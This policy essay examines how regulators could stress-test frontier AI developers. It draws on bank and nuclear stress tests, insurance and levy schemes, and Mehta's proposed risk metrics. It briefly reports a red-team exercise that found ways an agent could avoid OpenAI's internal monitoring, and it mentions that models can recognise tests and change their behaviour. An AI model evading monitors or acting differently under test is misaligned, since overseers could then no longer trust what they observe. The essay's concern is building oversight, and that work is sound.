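METR's staff at Anthropic are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank can't refuse its examiners a document or limit what they look at, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can only recommend changes. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential by law, so the public rarely learns what they found.

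Such access has already exposed weaknesses in one developer's safeguards. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the testing began, the system also didn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

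OpenAI had agreed to the test and might have closed that gap anyway. Still, specific findings seem to have prompted action here, as in the ECB's cyber test. The two researchers found the fault without a catastrophe scenario or an estimate of losses, but they needed access that most regulators don't have.

### Who holds which power

A bank supervisor can usually set a scenario, demand data, send inspectors, publish the results and make a bank act on them. Several bodies hold parts of these powers over AI developers, but some of the most useful parts depend on the developer's consent. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test models by agreement with the developers.

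| Power | Over banks | Over frontier developers today | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set scenarios | Bank of England, ECB, Federal Reserve | Nobody explicitly. UK financial regulators can require disruption tests if the Treasury designates a developer | A duty to answer a regulator's scenario. The EU may be able to start without one |
| Compel data | The same supervisors | European Commission on request; California and New York through set reports | In the US and UK, a general right to ask, including about unreleased models |
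| Inspect | The same supervisors | Commission can evaluate models; outside assessors have access by invitation | In the US and UK, a right of entry for officials or licensed assessors |
| Publish | The same supervisors, though often only totals | Developers publish their own reports; assessors publish by agreement | Authority to publish comparable results for each company |
| Impose consequences | The same supervisors, through capital requirements, orders and fines | Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model; California and New York can seek fines | In the US, power to delay a release or order a fix, and fines tied to revenue |

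## What would make an AI stress test change developers' behaviour?

A developer that does badly in a stress test will spend money on safety only if doing nothing would cost it more. That cost depends on what the regulator does with the result. It could publish the result, use it to set an insurance premium or a levy, or refuse to let the developer release its model.

The developer in the earlier example has shares worth $400 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $4 trillion. Better security would cost $6 billion a year and halve that chance.

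### The same safeguard under four rules

| Rule | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does it pay $6 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $2 billion | No |
| $1 trillion of compulsory insurance | $7 billion | Yes |
| A levy on the harm it could never pay for | $20 billion | Yes |
| No release without the safeguard | $2 billion, plus the profit from the release | If the release is worth more than $4 billion a year |

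Disclosure leaves the developer where it was, with a saving of $2 billion a year.

Suppose the law makes the developer buy $1 trillion of insurance that pays victims before the developer does. A fair premium is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year, and the safeguard cuts it to $5 billion, a saving of $5 billion. The remaining $3 trillion of harm would still bankrupt the company, so the safeguard also saves the shareholders the same $2 billion as before, for a total saving of $7 billion.

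Under the levy, the government charges the developer every year for the expected harm beyond its assets. The charge is 1 percent of $3.6 trillion, or $36 billion, and the safeguard halves it, saving the developer $18 billion. The safeguard also reduces the developer's expected loss of its own assets by $2 billion, so the total benefit to the developer is $20 billion, the same as the safeguard is worth to society. This total stays the same if the share price falls, because the levy then covers more of the harm.

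Under conditional release, the safeguard costs the developer a net $4 billion a year, after subtracting the developer's own $2 billion saving. If the new model would earn $1 billion a month, the developer will install the safeguard and has good reason to start before the model is ready. If the model would earn only $200 million a month, the developer would rather not release it.

### What could go wrong with each rule

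The main problem with compulsory insurance is the amount of cover needed. This developer won't buy the safeguard unless the policy covers at least $800 billion, and with $100 billion of cover the safeguard saves it only $2.5 billion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. American nuclear operators, required to carry insurance since the 1950s, have about $16 billion of joint cover for an accident. A government could sell the missing cover, but it might charge too little, as the American government long did for flood insurance.

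Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. Suppose the developer also has a 2 percent chance each year of a smaller accident costing $100 billion, and the safeguard halves that chance too. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer another $1 billion a year on average. If an insurer covers the accident and charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves nothing extra. Compulsory insurance could therefore make developers less careful unless insurers can inspect each developer's security and set its premium accordingly, or developers have to pay a large first part of any claim themselves.

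The levy depends on a probability that nobody knows. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. If the regulator were equally unsure about this developer, the levy could be anything from about $5 billion to $468 billion a year, and the upper figure is more than the company is worth. The decision to buy the safeguard is less sensitive to the probability, since the levy makes the safeguard worth buying at any yearly chance above 0.3 percent. A regulator could avoid much of the argument over the probability by charging a fixed fee for each missing safeguard. Here, any fee above $4 billion a year would be enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But a charge on this scale would normally need a vote in the legislature, and an EU-wide tax needs the agreement of every member government.

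A regulator can make a model's release conditional on safeguards without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it has to know which safeguards work. If checking them delays release by six months, a developer whose model would earn $1 billion a month loses $6 billion. A developer with an official permit also has little reason to do more than the permit requires. The European Commission can already restrict a model, but American agencies would need a new law to do so. Thieves can steal an unreleased model too, so the conditions would have to apply from when the developer's own staff start using it.

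The levy is the best of the four in theory. For the worst risks, conditional release looks more practical, because a regulator can judge a safeguard without agreeing with the developer about how likely a catastrophe is. Compulsory insurance seems better suited to accidents whose costs insurers can afford to cover.

### Why not make developers hold more capital?

Spare capital can absorb a bank's losses because those losses are financial. An AI developer could use spare capital to pay compensation after a catastrophe, but not to reverse the deaths of patients whose hospital's systems failed.

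A reserve would still give the developer more to lose, but it would need another $800 billion, twice the company's value, to make this developer buy the safeguard. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* that the large American banks have added just over $1 trillion of common equity since 2009. One developer would have to raise most of that amount and leave it idle.

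### A buffer of tests and restrictions

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a buffer like those used in banking, but made up of testing, isolation and limits on use. Macroprudential regulation deals with risks that build up across an industry, such as those from mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis. Mehta applies this approach to the models developers use internally, which are often their most capable and which few rules cover.

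The proposal has two layers. In one, developers and outside testers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which passes the reports to specialist groups with prepared responses. In the other, three metrics determine how tightly a developer must restrict each model.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

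ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much expert testing the model has had:

CRTH = the sum, over all teams of testers, of h × ι × α

Here h is a team's hours, ι (iota) is its independence from the developer, and α (alpha) is how much access it had to the model. The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its policies and limits its use of tools when testers try to make it do otherwise. Mehta gives no formula for the score.

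Mehta works through an invented "Model X", a research agent with about 400 users inside one company:

- Its ECAR is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for A and R, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.
- The developer's own team tested it for 1,200 hours, which count as only 360 because the team isn't independent. An outside contractor's 400 hours count as 196, and a national institute's 80 hours count as 32. The total of 588 is well below the required 1,000.
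- Its ARS is 0.62, and the minimum is 0.75.

The developer must therefore isolate the model further from the network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. It must also pay for more independent testing.

The formula for testing hours would also give developers in a hurry a reason to grant more access. Model X is 412 weighted hours short. A fully independent institute would need 1,030 hours to make up that shortfall with its current limited access, but only 412 with full access to the model's internals.

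ECAR is less suited to measuring the risk from a stolen model, because its autonomy and reach factors describe how the developer uses the model, and thieves would not keep to those limits. With both factors set to 1, Model X scores 3 × 10²⁶, nearly ten times the first estimate. Mehta proposes a minimum value for R so that an isolated model never looks harmless, but a regulator worried about theft should probably calculate the score twice, once with the developer's factors and once with both set to 1.

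The buffers would also tighten when AI improves quickly across the industry and relax when progress slows, much as some bank capital requirements rise during a credit boom. At the current pace of progress, they seem unlikely to relax soon.

Mehta is open about the ways this could fail and lists seven:

- The industry captures the regulator.
- The state abuses its access to developers.
- Only large companies can afford to comply.
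- Some countries stay out.
- Research slows down or goes into hiding.
- Developers race to finish before the rules tighten.
- Developers game the metrics.

Mehta considers gaming the most important problem and borrows a remedy from banking. Under the latest international standards, a bank can't use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure the standard method gives. A regulator could similarly publish standard tables for A and R, which would limit how far a developer could argue its score down.

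Mehta also says the comparison with banks has limits. No balance sheet records an AI model's capability, so auditors have nothing to check it against. Markets don't constantly reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in afterward. The proposal could therefore import "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank regulation work. In response, Mehta proposes treating the metrics as rough measures and testing them in a voluntary pilot.

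That seems right, because all the thresholds are placeholders, and nobody has shown that a model with 1,000 weighted hours of testing is safer than one with 588. But the proposal avoids the worst problem with the levy. It never converts a score into a probability or a sum of money, and a bad score leads to a restriction that makes the model less dangerous.

### What nuclear regulators did after Fukushima

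Europe has already run a large stress test of physical safeguards. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. Two weeks later, European leaders asked for a stress test of every nuclear plant in the EU. The countries took part voluntarily, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined them.

The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) describes the three steps of Europe's nuclear stress tests. Plant operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011, using regulators' specifications. National regulators, who could order changes, checked the operators' work by the end of the year. Then more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries examined the regulators' reports, sent over 2,000 written questions and visited all 17 participating countries. Reviewers could not join the team reviewing their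 own country.

The test covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather; the loss of electricity or cooling from any cause; and the management of a severe accident. Operators had to assume that their safety measures failed one after another, however unlikely that was (Galbusera, Giannopoulos and Ward, 2014, *Developing stress tests to improve the resilience of critical infrastructures*). For example, they had to work out whether the diesel generators would start if the grid connection failed and, if the generators failed too, how long the batteries would last and what staff could do before the fuel overheated. They also had to look for "cliff edges", points at which a small change, such as a slightly higher flood, would make things much worse.

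The European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) identified specific weaknesses. Staff at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake sensors on site. Many plants still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. National regulators found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all plants needed improvements, such as mobile generators and protected emergency equipment. The Commission estimated that these would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or roughly €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

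Regulators then followed up for years. Each country wrote an action plan by the end of 2012, and experts from across Europe reviewed the plans at a workshop of the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) in April 2013. Countries had to update the plans by the end of 2014 (Greenpeace, 2021). In 2014 the EU also changed its nuclear safety law to require regular joint reviews of particular subjects. The European Commission (2022) found significant progress in the ten years after Fukushima, but also room for improvement.

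Some of these upgrades would surely have happened anyway, since national regulators had seen the same disaster. But the common questions and outside reviewers probably made it harder for any one country to overlook a weakness. This didn't require estimating the cost or probability of a meltdown, or changing anyone's capital.

An AI stress test could assume a chain of failures, as the reactor tests did. The regulator would assume that a model behaves contrary to its training, then that monitoring fails to detect this, then that the access controls fail, and would ask at each stage how long staff have to stop the model. Finding that they have less than an hour would be as useful for an AI agent as for a reactor.

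Other parts of the nuclear test would be harder to copy. Nuclear regulators had decades of experience and could order plants to make changes. The review board thought the exercise took too much effort to repeat often, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. The test also left out sabotage and terrorism, the nuclear dangers most like the theft of a model. A separate group studied those, but it looked at countries' general methods rather than individual plants.

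### Testing the pension funds instead

Regulators could also test the developers' investors. A pension regulator would give large funds an AI catastrophe scenario and ask how it would affect their investments. The EU's pension regulator has already run stress tests despite a "huge backlash", according to Baxter in *EU stress tests*.

In the earlier example, a fund that owned 5 percent of every listed company stood to lose $50 billion on its other holdings, so it had a reason to want the safeguard. A test might make its managers notice that. But a pension regulator mainly cares whether a fund can pay its pensions, and the usual remedies, higher contributions or safer investments, don't make a model harder to steal.

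Selling the shares could make things worse, because a lower share price gives the developer less to lose. A test of investors would help more if funds kept their shares and had to report what they had asked the developer to do. Funds would still need enough votes to influence the developer, so this test can support a test of developers but can't really replace it.

### When everyone has read the scenario

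When more depends on a test, a company gains more from preparing for that test alone. American bank regulators have been arguing about this since October 2025, when the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and scenarios for public comment before using them. Business groups had sued, claiming that keeping them secret broke administrative law, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*.

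Aiken and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff who presented the plan, expected that outside comments would improve the models and that banks would plan their capital better. They acknowledged that the plan could also lead to a "model monoculture", in which all banks rely on the regulator's view of risk. Miran (2025), then a governor, supported the plan because the test had been obscure from the start and had never faced rigorous public scrutiny.

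In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, the dissenting governor, Barr (2025), expected banks to buy assets whose losses the published models underestimated and to take out temporary hedges that would not last in a real crisis. He also expected them to complain about the parts of the test that were too harsh and keep quiet about the rest, so each round of comments would make the test easier. Barr calculated that changes to three sets of models would by themselves have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a change to another model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

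*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any other since the system changed in 2020. That fits Barr's warning, but the banks may also have been safer. Barr suggested no longer using a formula to turn test results into capital requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). A test with smaller consequences can be tougher and less predictable, but it also gives banks less reason to act on the results.

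An AI regulator would face the same choice. An American developer that lost months of sales because of a secret scenario would probably sue, as the business groups did. Gaming might do less harm than it does in banking, though. A bank can rearrange its investments for a few weeks and then change them back, whereas a developer that expects a theft scenario has to make its model harder to steal, which is what the regulator wants.

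A regulator could publish the standard, for example that the developer must detect copying within an hour, but keep the drill's method and date secret so that the developer doesn't prepare for only one kind of theft. AI models can also recognize a test and change their behavior, which is another reason to favor controls that don't need the model's cooperation.

### Secrets and false comfort

A public report showing that a developer takes two weeks to notice a theft would be very useful to thieves. The nuclear regulators dealt with this problem by publishing their national safety reports and handling security separately. Operators were allowed to withhold details that might help an attacker.

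An AI regulator could publish which subjects it tested, how many serious faults it found at each developer and how many of those were past their repair deadline. It could describe a fault only after the developer had fixed it. Withholding details until then would reduce public pressure on developers somewhat, so the regulator would need the power to order repairs itself. The regulator would also hold a list of every developer's weaknesses, which someone might steal. Mehta suggests keeping model weights and user data out of the reports.

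A reassuring result can be dangerous too, if people take it as proof of safety. The EU tested 91 banks in 2010 and only seven failed, none of them Irish. The Irish government later had to nationalize the country's remaining banks, as City AM's *EU stress tests easier than 2010* reports.

An AI developer that passed would advertise it, and customers might trust its models with more than the test had covered. The regulator can limit this by not awarding an overall pass. It could instead list each developer's weaknesses, as the nuclear reports did for each plant even though none had to close. Listing what it didn't test would also help. Some false comfort would remain, but customers already rely on developers' own safety reports, which have the same problem.

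### Who writes the questions

Only a few companies build frontier models, and they know far more about them than any official does. They could shape a test without breaking any rule, because only they can say what is feasible. Something similar may have happened with the nuclear tests. When the specifications came out in May 2011, the Greens/EFA complained in *Nuclear stress tests* (2011) that pro-nuclear governments had kept important risks out and that the industry would get "a stress-free ride".

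Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join a developer, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the regulator to check what developers tell it. One of the eight seats on the nuclear review's board went to a representative of EU countries without nuclear plants, who had no industry to protect. An AI regulator could similarly give board seats to hospitals, banks and others who would suffer in its scenarios.

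The regulator could also misuse its powers. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand hidden access to their models or punish companies it dislikes. Limits on how officials use the data, a right of appeal to the courts and an expiry date on the law would help, but they would also slow the regulator, which matters more for AI than for nuclear plants.

### Developers that leave or stay out

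A strict test could push AI development toward companies and countries that aren't subject to it. Suppose the test leads a developer to add a safeguard that cuts its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 percent. The safeguard also raises the developer's prices, so customers move to an untested rival, which spends the extra revenue on a more powerful model. If the rival's risk rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, the public is no safer. Lending in Brazil shifted in a somewhat similar way when small banks replaced some of the credit that large banks had cut.

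A test that applies to anyone who sells in a large market can cover every developer above a certain capability level, wherever it is based. Few developers would give up Europe or the United States to avoid a $6 billion safeguard. Mehta thinks a common minimum standard in the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a lot. Countries sometimes join such schemes voluntarily. Belarus, which is outside the EU, let European regulators review its new nuclear plant and had carried out 17 of their 22 recommendations by 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

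Unlike a nuclear plant, however, an AI developer can move abroad, and a government that wants to lead in AI may refuse to slow its own companies down. A rule based on sales also can't constrain a developer that sells nothing and keeps its best model for its own use. For developers that refuse to comply, Mehta looks to other tools, such as export controls and checks built into chips.
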